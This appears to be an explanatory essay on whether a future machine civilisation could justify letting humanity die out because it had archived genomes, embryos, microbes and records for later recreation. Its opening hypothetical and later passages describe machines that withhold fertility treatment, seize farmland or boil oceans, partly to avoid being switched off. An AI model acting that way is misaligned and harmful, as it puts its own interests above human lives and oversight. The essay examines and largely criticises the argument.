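# Would a machine civilisation be justified in letting humanity go extinct if people could be recreated later?

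## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

The preservation argument concludes that a society of machines could permissibly let humanity die out, provided the machines had first stored what they would need to make people again. Philosophers have long asked what, if anything, would be bad about a world without people. The argument complicates that question because it assumes the machines could undo humanity's extinction.

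Suppose that centuries from now machines run their own mines, power stations and factories, and no longer need people for anything. About ten thousand humans are left, most of them too old to have children. The machines could help, because they have spare land and the medicine to restore fertility. Instead they take blood and tissue from everyone alive, sample the microbes in people's guts and on their skin, copy every book and recording they can find, and scan the brains of those who agree, hoping to keep their memories. Sixty years later the last person dies. The machines keep the collection cold and well maintained. They reason that they have done nothing terrible, since they can recreate people whenever they want.

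A machine civilisation is a society of artificial agents, like this one, that can sustain itself and decide humanity's fate. The archive is what it has stored. Recreation means making a living human population from the archive after no humans are left. Today's AI systems are not a machine civilisation, because people still build, power and repair the hardware they run on.

### The six premises

The machines' reasoning takes one sentence to state, but it needs six claims to work:

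1. The machines can store everything they would need to make people again.
2. The people they made from it would be humanity again.
3. The people who die have no claim strong enough to forbid it.
4. A period without humans is not a serious loss, or what the machines do with that period outweighs the loss.
5. Nothing important disappears that the archive does not hold.
6. Recreation will happen when there is reason for it.

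The claims about storage, identity and recreation amount to a prediction that humanity would come back. The other claims concern how bad its absence would be, including what the machines owe the last people and what would be lost permanently.

Premises 1 and 5 are easy to confuse. A seed bank with every variety of wheat lets a farmer grow wheat again, but it does not restore the harvests missed while the fields lay empty. Similarly, an archive might be good enough to produce healthy children but still lack something that mattered, such as a skill no recording captured or an idea that someone living during the gap would have had.

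Storing the data also doesn't guarantee that machines will want to use it. *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon*, a proposal to leave records for whatever civilisation follows a catastrophe, raises the question of how to make that civilisation interested in reconstructing *Homo sapiens* and human culture. Even a perfect archive brings nobody back if the machines never use it, so premise 6 is about what will happen rather than what could happen.

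The argument needs all six premises, so a person can find each one likely and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Someone who gave each premise a 90 per cent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, should give all six together about a 53 per cent chance. The premises are not independent (if storage fails, recreation fails with it), so the figure is only an illustration.

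Most people would probably accept a weaker claim, that if humanity is going to die out anyway, it is better to leave an archive than to leave nothing. But that claim only compares two ways for humanity to end. It doesn't justify the machines in letting humanity die out when they could have kept people alive.

### Extinction, temporary and final

In the strict biological sense, humanity is extinct when no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses this definition and separates extinction from the loss of reproductive viability, the point at which a population can no longer replace itself. The ten thousand people in the example may have passed that point decades before the last death. Even then they were not extinct, and the machines' medicine could still have saved the population. The machines' decision was therefore spread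 over sixty years, during which they could have changed their minds.

Going extinct is the process by which the last humans die, and being extinct is the state afterwards, in which no humans exist. Temporary extinction is a period with no living humans that ends in recreation. Nobody could tell it apart from final extinction by inspecting the world while it lasted, because the two differ only in whether the machines later recreate people from the frozen material they have stored. When the machines let the last people die, they can predict or promise that the extinction will be temporary, but they cannot know it.

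Frozen embryos complicate the definition of extinction. If a stored embryo counted as a living human being, a machine civilisation that kept one viable would not have let humanity go extinct and would have nothing to justify. The preservation argument therefore makes sense only if embryos count as part of the archive rather than as survivors. Successors raise a similar difficulty. Sienicki and Sienicki note that anyone who thinks descendants or other successors could carry on humanity's prospects has to define continuity. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on reducing extinction risk from AI, treats even "human survival" as open to debate, because it may become unclear what counts as human. A machine civilisation that regarded itself as humanity's child could claim that humanity had never ended. That defence differs from the preservation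 argument, which assumes that people are gone but can be recreated.

Philosophers' views about extinction fall into three families. On the equivalence view, extinction is bad or wrong only to the extent that the process of going extinct is. On the further-loss view, being extinct is a loss in addition to any harm people suffer in the process. On the pro-extinctionist view, being extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

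How much an archive matters depends heavily on which of these views a person holds. A pro-extinctionist has no use for one, because they would see recreation as undoing an improvement. For someone who holds the equivalence view, nearly everything depends on how the last people live and die, and an archive affects that mainly by consoling them or failing to. An archive might win over a further-loss theorist, because recreation would make the loss temporary instead of permanent. It is slightly odd that the preservation argument appeals most to people who already think an empty world is bad.

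### Justification and self-interest

A machine civilisation could have many reasons to prefer a world without people, such as having more land and energy and nobody left who might try to switch it off. Those reasons would explain its choice without justifying it, just as wanting a car explains a theft. A justification must still hold when the interests of the people who die are counted. The machines' gains can count towards a justification under premise 4, but only if what they do in the centuries without people has value that others should recognise, beyond the fact that the machines want it.

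A reason for keeping people alive might persuade a machine without showing that the machine owes people anything. For example, *Epistle to the Successor*, a letter to a future AI, appeals to that AI's interest in having its own property rights respected.

Asking whether the machines would be justified also assumes that they can act on moral reasons. If they cannot, the people who built them would have to justify the choice, because they decided in advance, or neglected to decide, what the machines would do as the last humans were dying.

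### Three versions of "allowing"

"Letting humanity die out" can describe very different conduct. In the mildest version, the machines stand by while births fall to zero, and nobody dies earlier than they otherwise would. If everyone has freely decided against children, it is hard to see how the machines could help, except by persuading people to change their minds or raising children whom no living person had asked for. If people want children and cannot have them, as may be true of some of the ten thousand, the machines are refusing help to particular people who would welcome it.

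Withholding rescue from a disaster is harsher. If the machines had a vaccine for a pandemic, or could deflect an asteroid, and did nothing, people would die decades early, many of them in pain and against their will. The fact that the machines did not cause the disaster may not be enough to excuse them, since few people think it is enough to excuse a bystander who watches a child drown in shallow water. It also matters how much the machines would have to give up to rescue people, and whether people had reason to rely on them.

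The machines might instead take the resources people live on. They could cover farmland with solar panels or divert rivers to cool their computers, and people would starve. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI* describes an extreme case in which a superintelligent AI boils the oceans to run power plants while it turns the Earth into a fleet of self-copying space probes. The machines need not wish anyone harm, since the deaths would be a by-product of taking the land or water.

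If the machines seize the farmland, it is hard to say that they merely allow humanity to die out. A rough test is whether humanity would have died out without the machines. It would have in the cases of falling births and the asteroid, but not in this one, where the machines create the threat. Someone who drains the lake a village drinks from kills the villagers, even if he only wanted the lake bed, and storing their DNA first does not make the killing less serious. Anyone who defends this version has to show that people's claims against being killed are too weak to forbid it, and most moral philosophers think those claims are stronger than claims to be helped.

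The test does not settle every case. Suppose people handed all their farming over to the machines generations ago, and the machines now stop. People would also starve if the machines vanished overnight, so by that comparison stopping looks like withdrawing aid. But if the machines had never existed, people would still know how to farm, which makes stopping look more like causing their deaths. Falling births can be hard to classify for the same reason, for example if couples have no children because machines own nearly all the land and housing. A machine civilisation that says it merely stood by would have to show how people came to need its help.

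### Who argues like this

The hope that machines might preserve something of humanity after it dies out is older than computers. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a survey of 150 years of writing about evolving machines, reports that some writers saw them as a way to extend humanity's reach beyond its own extinction. More recent proposals involve restoring biological life. Next Nature's *Humans could recolonize Earth after mass extinctions with ectogenesis* suggests storing frozen embryos in deep bunkers, or in automated spacecraft for longer disasters, then thawing them once the surface is habitable and gestating them outside the body (ectogenesis). Scientific American's *Noah's Spaceship* describes a craft small enough to be a CubeSat (a miniature satellite built from ten-centimetre units), carrying an AI system, the DNA information of every species on Earth and a 3-D printer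 to make "the seeds of life".

The idea also appears in public debate about AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract chains of reasoning from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series, from April 2018 to March 2026. They collected 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, 209 of them about existential risk, and grouped the arguments on each side by the causal story they relied on. One optimistic argument, traced to two speakers, is that a single catastrophe could end all life on Earth, but AI, DNA storage and 3-D printing could reproduce synthetic life and send it to other planets. In this account, AI-led missions could then place human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule, which would preserve something of humanity even if humanity on Earth ended. A related argument, traced to four speakers, is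 that machines could carry humanity's legacy beyond Earth even if biological humans die.

At most six speakers on one podcast are too few to show how common the idea is, and the catalogue's wording is not verbatim, because language models produced it by merging similar arguments. The catalogue does show that people appeal to the archive to explain why extinction is less of a worry. But they leave unclear whether "something of humanity" means a library, a gene bank or a living population, and premises 2 and 5 depend on which. Such gaps are normal in conversation. Koçak and colleagues found at least one unstated premise behind 76 per cent of the conclusions, and speakers left value judgements unstated more often than any other kind of premise.

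Koçak and colleagues compare the views of two computer scientists in the wider debate on AI risk. Yann LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about what the technology will do. Across the existential-risk debate as a whole, differences over values made up only about 11 per cent of the root disagreements, meaning those that do not derive from some other disagreement. The preservation argument reopens the question of whether human extinction is unacceptable. Better forecasts could help with questions about storage and whether recreation will happen, but they cannot settle what the machines owe the dying.

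Reser's *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory* (2022) comes closer to the full scenario, because it includes a surviving machine civilisation, an archive and a recreation. Most of the work sets out a design for such an AI, but Reser also proposes that AI could continue civilisation after people are gone. If human DNA were left over, the AI could clone people and "bring us back Jurassic Park style". Reser calls this proposal "von Neumann's Ark", presumably after Noah's ark and John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out how a machine could build copies of itself. Reser offers it as insurance in case humanity is lost, and does not say that the AI may let people die because it holds their DNA.

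The nearest thing to premise 4 is in a paper on mathematical logic. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018) conjectures that computers may have to take temporary control of much of civilisation's destiny if global warming makes the Earth uninhabitable. It describes the danger as "tragic but temporary", provided that robots could repair the climate within a few thousand years and somebody had saved frozen human embryos. A few thousand years without people looks short compared with the four billion years of life on Earth. But the embryos in that passage are a remedy for a disaster that nobody managed to stop, whereas the machines in the example had the medicine and the land, and sixty years to use them. Fire insurance reduces a householder's loss, but it doesn't entitle the fire brigade to let the house burn. To justify letting humanity go extinct, the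 machines would also need premises 3 and 4, and neither follows from the fact that frozen embryos can be preserved.

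## What biological material would be needed to make people again?

A human genome is about three billion letters long, and a machine civilisation could store that text almost indefinitely. To turn it into a newborn, the machines would have to build the DNA, put it into an egg, add the chemical marks that control which genes a cell uses, bring the pregnancy to term without a mother, and supply the microbes that babies normally pick up from other people. By 2026 nobody had completed all of these steps for any mammal, and some of them had never worked.

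How much work remains depends on what the archive holds:

| What the archive holds | What the machines still have to do |
|---|---|
| Sequence data only | Build the DNA, obtain an egg, set the marks, gestate, supply microbes |
| Frozen blood or skin cells | Obtain an egg, reset the marks, gestate, supply microbes |
| Frozen eggs and sperm | Fertilise, gestate, supply microbes |
| Frozen embryos | Gestate, supply microbes |

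The machines in the opening example took blood and tissue from ten thousand people, most of them too old to have children. That example belongs in the second row, unless the machines also had eggs or embryos left in fertility clinics.

### Storing the sequence

Storing people's genomes would be the easy part. Each of the genome's three billion positions holds one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the whole sequence needs about 750 megabytes. Everyone inherits one set of chromosomes from each parent, which doubles the figure to 1.5 gigabytes. But any two people's genomes match at well over 99 per cent of positions, so the machines could store one reference genome in full and record only how each other person's differs from it. In 2009 a group of computer scientists used this method to fit the genome of James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, into about 4 megabytes.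 At 4 megabytes each, the genomes of 8.2 billion people would take about 33 petabytes, or some 1,600 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Storing them all in full would take about 12 exabytes, 375 times as much.

The true figure would be somewhat higher, because sequencing machines in 2009 could not read the most repetitive stretches of the genome. The method also makes every record depend on the reference genome. The machine civilisation would want many copies of that file, because the other 8.2 billion would be useless without it.

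Researchers at the University of Southampton have already written a human genome onto a medium meant to outlast humanity. The university's *Human genome stored on 'everlasting' memory crystal* (2024) describes a disc, equivalent to fused quartz, in which lasers cut structures as small as 20 nanometres. The team calls it a 5D memory crystal because each structure stores information in two optical properties as well as in its position. In Technology Networks' *5D memory crystal could preserve human DNA for billions of years*, team leader Peter Kazansky says that four orientations of the structures represent the four DNA letters. The disc holds his own DNA along with data from a public reference genome, and the team had each letter sequenced 150 times to guard against errors. The largest discs withstand temperatures up to 1,000 °C and hold 360 terabytes each, so 92 would be enough for the genomes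 of everyone alive today.

The disc now sits in a salt cave at Hallstatt in Austria, with a visual key showing the chemical elements, the structure of DNA and a man and a woman. Smithsonian magazine's *In case humans go extinct this memory crystal will store our genome* cites Thomas Heinis, a data researcher at Imperial College London, who doubts that the plan is workable because nobody knows who might find the disc or whether they could read it. A machine civilisation that had written its own discs would have less trouble finding and reading them. But it would then have to make people from the data, and the University of Southampton acknowledges that it is not yet possible to create a person from genetic information alone.

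### Turning a sequence into DNA

Chemists make DNA by joining short strands into longer ones, and errors and breakages accumulate as the strands grow. In 2010 Craig Venter's team built the genome of a bacterium, about one million letters long, and started it up inside an existing bacterial cell. By 2025 an international consortium had made synthetic versions of all the chromosomes of baker's yeast, about 12 million letters in total. A human genome is about 250 times longer. Ilic (2025), in *Engineered proxies and the illusion of de-extinction*, reports that George Church, a pioneer of synthetic genomics, calls synthesis on this scale a "cold-fusion-level" challenge. The Synthetic Human Genome Project, which the British charity Wellcome launched in 2025 with £10 million, aims over five years to develop the tools for making a single human chromosome, about 2 per cent of the genome.

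Editing the DNA of a living relative avoids having to write a whole genome. Colossal Biosciences, a Texas company that Church co-founded, announced in April 2025 that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out about 12,000 years ago. The company recovered DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth and a 72,000-year-old ear bone, then made 20 edits to the DNA of grey wolf cells. It moved the nuclei of those cells into dog eggs emptied of their own nuclei, the cloning technique that produced Dolly the sheep. Large domestic dogs carried the pregnancies, and three pups were born. Ilic counts only two live births from 45 embryos, so the third pup presumably came from a separate attempt.

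Independent biologists mostly rejected the company's description of the animals. Vincent Lynch of the University at Buffalo told NPR's *A biotech company says it has bred three pups* (2025) that each was "a gray wolf clone with some mutations". Fifteen of the edits, in 14 genes, copied dire wolf variants. The other five did not come from the dire wolf, according to The Wildlife Society's *Are dire wolves back and what would that mean*. For one of these, which gave the pups pale coats, the company borrowed from domestic dogs because the dire wolf's own version can cause blindness and deafness in grey wolves. The IUCN SSC Canid Specialist Group's *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025), a statement by the main international body of experts on wild dogs, says grey wolves and dire wolves differ in thousands of genes and finds no evidence that the pups look like dire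 wolves.

Colossal Biosciences defends its claim to have brought back dire wolves by defining its goal as "functional de-extinction". Its *Colossal Dire Wolves Brought Back From 12,000-Year Extinction Through Revolutionary Gene Editing* uses the term for making an animal that resembles an extinct species and shares its core genes. Yet in Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'*, the company's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, describes the animals as grey wolves with 20 edits and insists that Colossal said so from the beginning.

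Editing a living relative's genome looks much less promising for human beings. Chimpanzees, their closest living relatives, differ from them at about 35 million single letters and in millions of places where one species has gained or lost a stretch of DNA, so twenty edits would remove very little of the difference. The machines would have a large advantage over Colossal, which had to work from about 91 per cent of a reconstructed genome, because they could collect complete sequences from living people. They could also freeze those people's cells, which would make building DNA from scratch unnecessary.

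### Finding an egg

A nucleus needs an egg to develop into an embryo. The egg's cytoplasm, the material surrounding the nucleus, contains the proteins and RNA that control the embryo's first divisions before its own genes switch on. The egg also passes on its mitochondria, the structures that release energy from food. They have their own small ring of DNA, with 37 genes, which the machines would lose if they stored only the chromosomes.

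Scientists have cloned an extinct animal, the bucardo, using frozen cells and another species' eggs. The last of these Spanish wild goats died in 2000, and scientists had kept some of her skin cells. *Production of Cloned Bighorn Sheep Embryos Using ISCNT via HMC* describes how they fused those cells with eggs from domestic goats and placed the embryos in Spanish ibex or ibex-goat hybrids. According to Ilic, they implanted 57 embryos in 2003 and got one live birth. The kid had a fatal lung defect and died within ten minutes, or after seven according to *De-Extinction*. Even a healthy kid could not have restored the bucardo, because she would have had no male of her kind to breed with.

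Cloning has been more successful since then. *Endangered Przewalski's Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* reports two male foals cloned from one stallion's cells, which were frozen in 1980. Domestic horses supplied the eggs and carried the pregnancies. A table in *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* shows that another species' eggs were used as early as 1957, to produce fertile clones of a dark-spotted frog.

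These successes all relied on close relatives. If chimpanzees still existed after the last human died, their eggs would be the obvious ones to try. Human cells in a dish can get their energy from chimpanzee mitochondria, but that is a long way from making a baby. Researchers in Oregon cloned human embryos in 2013 and took stem cells from them, but even with human eggs, nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned child.

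The machines would therefore do better to store human eggs, and they might not need many donors. A girl is born with at least several hundred thousand immature eggs and uses very few of them. In July 2026 researchers from the University of Leeds reported lambs born from very immature eggs that they had matured in the laboratory, a first for a large animal. Qubit's *Éretlen petesejtekből születtek egészséges bárányok, ami áttörést hozhat a lombikprogramokban* (2026) reports that about 60 per cent of the eggs matured and the team fertilised about 30 per cent of those, so roughly 18 in every 100 became embryos. Eighteen ewes received the embryos and gave birth to five lambs, one of which has since had two lambs of her own. Nobody has yet shown that human eggs matured this way can be fertilised. If they can, frozen ovarian tissue from a few women could supply many eggs, but the machines would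 have to take it before the women grew old.

Eggs made from stem cells would remove even that limit. Japanese researchers have bred healthy mice from such eggs since 2016. In 2025 the Oregon group made 82 human eggs by a different method, putting skin-cell nuclei into donated eggs and making them discard half their chromosomes. After fertilisation about 9 per cent grew for roughly six days, but these embryos had the wrong chromosomes, and each attempt used up a donated egg.

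Some laboratories make embryo models without an egg, using stem cells that arrange themselves like an early embryo. In 2023, one human model reached a stage resembling a real embryo about 14 days after fertilisation. These stem-cell models are useful for studying miscarriage and early development, but none has grown into a live animal of any species.

### Setting the marks that control genes

A skin cell and a nerve cell from the same person have nearly the same DNA but behave differently, largely because chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging keep different genes switched off in each. Newly synthesised DNA lacks the pattern of marks found in a living cell, and DNA taken from a blood cell has blood-cell marks, which an embryo cannot use.

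Sperm and eggs add a further complication, called imprinting. For roughly a hundred human genes, only the copy from one particular parent is active. The information about which parent a copy came from is held in chemical marks on the DNA, not in the sequence itself. Children missing the same small piece of chromosome 15 develop Prader-Willi syndrome if the faulty copy came from their father and Angelman syndrome if it came from their mother. Mouse embryos that get both sets of chromosomes from females normally die before birth, even though they have a full set of genes.

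In cloning, the egg has to erase an adult cell's marks and set new ones within days, and it often does this badly. Ilic lists epigenetic abnormalities (faults in these marks), metabolic disorders and shortened lives among the common results. Researchers can read many of the marks, so the machines could store them as data alongside the sequence, but writing them back is much harder. In 2025 a team in Shanghai rewrote the marks at seven imprinted regions in mouse embryos made from two sperm, and two of 259 embryos grew into adults. The experiment shows that marks can be corrected deliberately, but also that even a small correction can involve many failures, some of which would be children in a human programme.

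Frozen sperm, eggs and embryos already carry the right epigenetic marks. They are by far the safest material for an archive meant to last a few centuries.

### Gestation without a mother

A human embryo can still develop into a baby after being frozen for three decades. Thaddeus Pierce was born in Ohio on 26 July 2025 from an embryo that a couple had made through IVF in 1994. Guinness World Records' *The 30-year-old infant* gives the embryo's time in storage as at least 31 years and 56 days, but that figure includes the pregnancy. The clinic transferred the embryo in November 2024, so it had been frozen for about 30.5 years. The couple had frozen three embryos. Two survived to be transferred, as Semafor's *World's 'oldest baby' is born from 30-year-old embryo* (2025) reports, and one became a baby.

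Cells that survive thirty years of freezing may not survive a million. Deep cold stops nearly all chemistry, but natural radiation keeps breaking DNA, and frozen cells cannot repair it. At about one milligray a year, the dose over a million years would be a thousand grays, about two hundred times what usually kills a person. Good shielding would slow the damage, but for very long gaps the machines would probably need to fall back on the quartz discs and build genomes from scratch.

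Thaddeus Pierce also had a mother to carry him. The most advanced substitute so far is a bag or tank of artificial amniotic fluid in which a fetus gets oxygen and nutrients through its umbilical cord. MIT Technology Review's *Everything you need to know about artificial wombs* (2023) reports that researchers had tested the Philadelphia system, called EXTEND, on about 300 lambs, which survived for three or four weeks. A Barcelona group reached 12 days in 2023 and has now reached 21, according to Onda Cero's *BCNatal aconsegueix mantenir un fetus prematur en una placenta artificial*. El Español's *La incubadora líquida que reproduce las funciones del útero materno para neonatos* (2026) calls that the longest run announced, but Pérez (2026), in *La investigació fetal avança a Barcelona*, reports 28 days for Philadelphia.

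Gaia, one of the Barcelona sheep, was developing normally more than 17 months after leaving the system, the team told Informativos Telecinco (*Crean una incubadora líquida para bebés "extremadamente prematuros" que imita el útero*, 2026). The team hopes to begin human trials in late 2028 or early 2029, and Onda Cero says general clinical use is unlikely before 2035.

All of this work starts late in pregnancy. FDA (2023), a briefing by the US medicines regulator, describes the devices as treatments for extremely premature infants. The lambs had already spent most of their roughly five months of gestation inside a ewe. Asimov Press' *To Be Born in a Bag* points out that growing an animal from embryo to birth is a separate and more ambitious goal, because an early embryo has no cord to connect to a machine. It has to burrow into the lining of a womb and grow a placenta there.

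Scientists have kept human embryos alive in a dish for 13 days. The Barcelona device is for babies born from 22 weeks of pregnancy, which is about 140 days after fertilisation, since doctors start counting some two weeks earlier. Nobody has kept a human embryo or fetus alive outside a body during the roughly 127 days in between. This is partly because a dozen countries ban growing human embryos past 14 days. Existing methods are also limited, since monkey embryos have lasted only to about day 25 in a dish, and mouse embryos taken from the womb only to about the middle of pregnancy.

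In Geo News' *Scientists hatch live chicks in artificial egg, 'stepping stone' toward artificial wombs*, Colossal says it moved early bird embryos into a 3D-printed shell and hatched healthy chicks after 18 days. This latest result fills less of the gap than the publicity suggests, because birds develop outside their mothers anyway and never need a placenta.

Using an animal surrogate would also be difficult. Dogs could carry wolf pups, but a chimpanzee could not carry a human child to term, because a newborn human weighs about twice as much as a newborn chimpanzee and has a much larger head. The machines would have to remove the child very early and finish its gestation in something like the Barcelona tank.

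The machines would need to manage without mothers only once, however. If the first girls grew up healthy, they could later choose to carry other embryos from the archive, and their own children would need no machine. Producing that first group would still take many attempts. Qubit says about 20 per cent of embryos transferred in ordinary IVF lead to a birth, and at that rate a hundred babies would require about 500 embryos. At the rate Ilic gives for the dire wolf project, they would require about 2,250, and a new artificial womb might have a lower success rate than either. The machines could learn a good deal by bringing one child from embryo to birth while people were still alive to help if it went wrong.

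Proposals to settle other planets with frozen embryos face the same problem. A small robotic ship would carry the embryos, and machines would build a settlement and grow food there, then thaw, gestate and raise the first colonists. Embryos weigh almost nothing and can withstand accelerations that would kill an adult. But the journey might take thousands of years, with cosmic rays damaging the DNA throughout, and the ship would have to carry every microbe the children needed. A machine civilisation on Earth would avoid the journey and could maintain its equipment, but it would still need the artificial womb, the microbes and some way for machines to raise children.

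### The microbes that DNA leaves out

A person's body contains roughly as many bacteria as human cells. Each bacterium has its own genome, and human DNA doesn't contain the instructions for building one, so even a perfect sequence of a person's chromosomes would contain no information about most of the organisms in that person's gut.

Babies acquire their microbes mainly at birth and in the following months, from their mother's birth canal, gut and skin, from other people in the household and from their surroundings. Breast milk supplies more bacteria, along with sugars that the baby cannot digest but certain gut bacteria can. Rutgers University's *A Global Microbiome Preservation Effort Enters Its Growth Phase* lists caesarean births and formula feeding among the practices that can reduce the diversity of gut microbes, with higher risks of allergies, autoimmune diseases and metabolic disorders.

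A mammal can live without microbes. Researchers have delivered animals by caesarean and raised them in sterile chambers, and germ-free mice survive and can breed. But their immune systems are underdeveloped, they need extra vitamins that bacteria would normally make, and they have to eat more to maintain their weight. They also respond differently to stress and are vulnerable to infection outside their chambers. No human child has grown up without microbes, so nobody knows how severe the effects would be.

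Microbes from soil, food and animals would probably soon colonise children in a machine-run nursery, and these might be poor substitutes for the microbes that evolved alongside people. The machines would need to supply the right microbes early.

The Microbiota Vault, founded in 2018 on the model of the Svalbard seed vault in Norway, is the closest existing equivalent to this part of the archive. It keeps frozen stool and fermented food in Zurich and aims for 10,000 samples by 2029. Rutgers University says its scientists have collected more than 2,000 specimens. Live Science's *'It is our obligation to future generations'* gives a lower count of 1,204 stool samples and 190 food samples, from seven countries, stored at −80 °C. *Intestinal microbiota research from a global perspective* contrasts the vault, which freezes whole communities, with another project that isolates and stores single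 strains. Whole communities look safer for recreating people. *A complete guide to human microbiomes* estimates that about 80 per cent of the body's bacteria remain unknown, and machines could not rebuild a community from a list that omits most of its members. However, freezing whole stool also preserves harmful microbes.

Freezing preserves some microbes better than others. Teo, Lavrinienko and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating long-term stool preservation methods for maximizing the recovery*, took stool from 15 Swiss infants, children and adults and froze it using eight treatments at each of two temperatures. After a year they thawed the samples and grew bacteria from them. The cultures were about as diverse as those from fresh stool, and simple freezing worked as well as expensive chemicals. But the frozen samples had lost some strict anaerobes, bacteria that live only without oxygen,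 and samples posted overnight before freezing were less diverse. The study covered only one year and left out fungi, so it is only weak evidence of what would survive for centuries.

Live Science adds that nobody has proved that frozen microbes can restore a human gut. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since doctors already treat recurrent *Clostridioides difficile* infections with frozen donor stool, and it often works. But those patients are mostly adults who still have many microbes of their own. Giving newborns a complete community would be harder, with no healthy person nearby to replenish it. *Gifting future scientists the past through well-preserved specimens of modern microbial ecosystems* leaves open whether revived organisms could survive without continuous human help. If one attempt failed, the machines could at least try again with another frozen sample.

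### How many people the archive must include

A handful of healthy babies would not be enough to restart a population. Everyone carries some harmful gene variants that do damage only when a child inherits a copy from both parents. If the parents are closely related, that happens more often. Geneticists therefore track heterozygosity, the chance that two copies of a gene drawn at random from the population differ. In a population of constant size it falls over the generations according to

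$$H_t = H_0\left(1-\frac{1}{2N_e}\right)^t$$

where *H₀* is the heterozygosity at the start and *t* is the number of generations. *Nₑ* is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose variation at the same rate. It is usually smaller than the headcount, because some people have many children and others have none. The formula works because *Nₑ* people carry 2*Nₑ* copies of each gene. Two copies in the next generation have a 1 in 2*Nₑ* chance of descending from the same one, in which case they are identical unless one has mutated.

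| Effective population | Heterozygosity left after 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 65% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 90% | 37% |
| 500 | 99% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99.95% | 99.5% |

Fast growth prevents most of this loss. The world's 3,000 or so Przewalski's horses descend from 12 animals caught between 1898 and 1947. Because the population grew instead of staying at 12 for a hundred generations, it has kept far more variation than the top row suggests.

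Published estimates of the smallest workable human population vary widely. Conservation biologists long used a rule of thumb that an effective population of 50 avoids severe inbreeding in the short term and 500 preserves the ability to adapt, and some now recommend doubling both numbers. For a starship voyage lasting many generations, the anthropologist John Moore suggested about 160 people in 2002. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated that a crew starting with 98 people could survive a voyage of 6,300 years if it carefully controlled who had children with whom. Cameron Smith's 2014 estimate was between 14,000 and 44,000, which was meant to let the population survive a catastrophe with its genetic variety intact and without such control.

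An archive makes the smaller numbers more realistic. A starship's crew has only the genes it set out with, whereas machines could add people from storage in every generation. Conservationists hope for the same benefit from the cloned horses, whose donor's genes are scarce in the living population. If the machines kept adding people until the population was large, a first generation of a hundred might be enough genetically.

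Preserving all of humanity's variation is a much larger task than founding a healthy population. Fifty people chosen at random carry, on average, about 99 per cent of humanity's heterozygosity, because most of it comes from common variants. They carry very few of the rare ones. If a variant makes up a fraction *p* of all copies of a gene, the chance that a random sample of *n* people misses it is

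$$(1-p)^{2n}$$

because each person carries two copies and every one of them has to be something else. A variant that makes up 1 per cent of copies has a 37 per cent chance of escaping a sample of 50 people but only about a 0.2 per cent chance of escaping 300. For a variant at 1 in 100,000, even a sample of 10,000 people fails about 82 per cent of the time. Among 8.2 billion people that variant would have around 164,000 copies, so it is hardly unique. To have a 95 per cent chance of including it, the machines would need about 150,000 people.

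Real samples are seldom random. Existing genetic databases overrepresent people of European descent, and they could miss a variant that is common in one mountain valley but occurs nowhere else. Most rare variants have no noticeable effect or are slightly harmful, so the recreated population could be healthy without them. However, a few may matter a great deal, for example by protecting against a disease that has not yet appeared.

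The machines could avoid choosing a sample by sequencing everyone, which would take 33 petabytes of storage, but they would have to do it while billions of people were still alive. In the opening example, they started when ten thousand people were left. If those survivors were drawn at random from today's population, most variants with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 would already have been lost.

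## Could upbringing, culture and memories be restored?

If the artificial wombs work and the machines have a hundred healthy babies to raise, someone or something will have to hold the children, talk to them and teach them how to live. The archive might help, but "preserving culture" can mean three different things. The machines could, for example, keep a recording of a lullaby. They could keep the practice of singing it to babies, which lasts only as long as one person learns it from another. Or they could try to keep one woman's memory of hearing it from her grandmother, which exists only in her brain.

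Records are by far the easiest to keep. In 2010 Google estimated that the world had about 130 million different books. At roughly a megabyte of plain text each, they would fill 130 terabytes, about a third of what one of the largest quartz discs can hold. Films and sound recordings would need much more room, but a machine civilisation could find it. Practices and memories are harder to keep, and babies would need the practices first.

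### What children need from other people

The best evidence on what happens to children without close care comes from Romania, where the state once kept many thousands of abandoned children in institutions. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* describes typical conditions in such places: many children per carer, a rigid timetable, long periods alone and very little engagement from staff.

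In 2001 the Bucharest Early Intervention Project began the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months, and excluded any with genetic syndromes or fetal alcohol syndrome. They drew names from a hat to place half the children with foster families they had found and trained, while the other half stayed in institutional care. Another 72 children, who had always lived with their own families, served as a comparison. Without the random draw, foster parents might have picked the healthiest children, which would have made foster care look better than it was.

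At four and a half years old, the foster children had an average IQ of about 81, compared with 73 for the children assigned to stay in institutions and 109 for those who had never lived in one. Foster care helped, but *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* cites the remaining gap as an example of incomplete recovery. Some benefits lasted, since *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports an effect at age 16. The trial probably understates what families can do, because the researchers did not stop the other children from leaving the institutions later. By about age 12, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, the children had spent between 4 and 100 per cent of their lives in an institution.

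The length of the deprivation also seems to matter. A separate British study followed 165 children adopted from Romanian institutions. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that those who had spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected, while problems were markedly more common among those who had spent longer. Nobody assigned the length of stay at random, so other differences between the children may explain part of the pattern. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* reports that adoptees who had psychological therapy or special educational support in childhood tended to improve more, even after accounting for how long they had been deprived.

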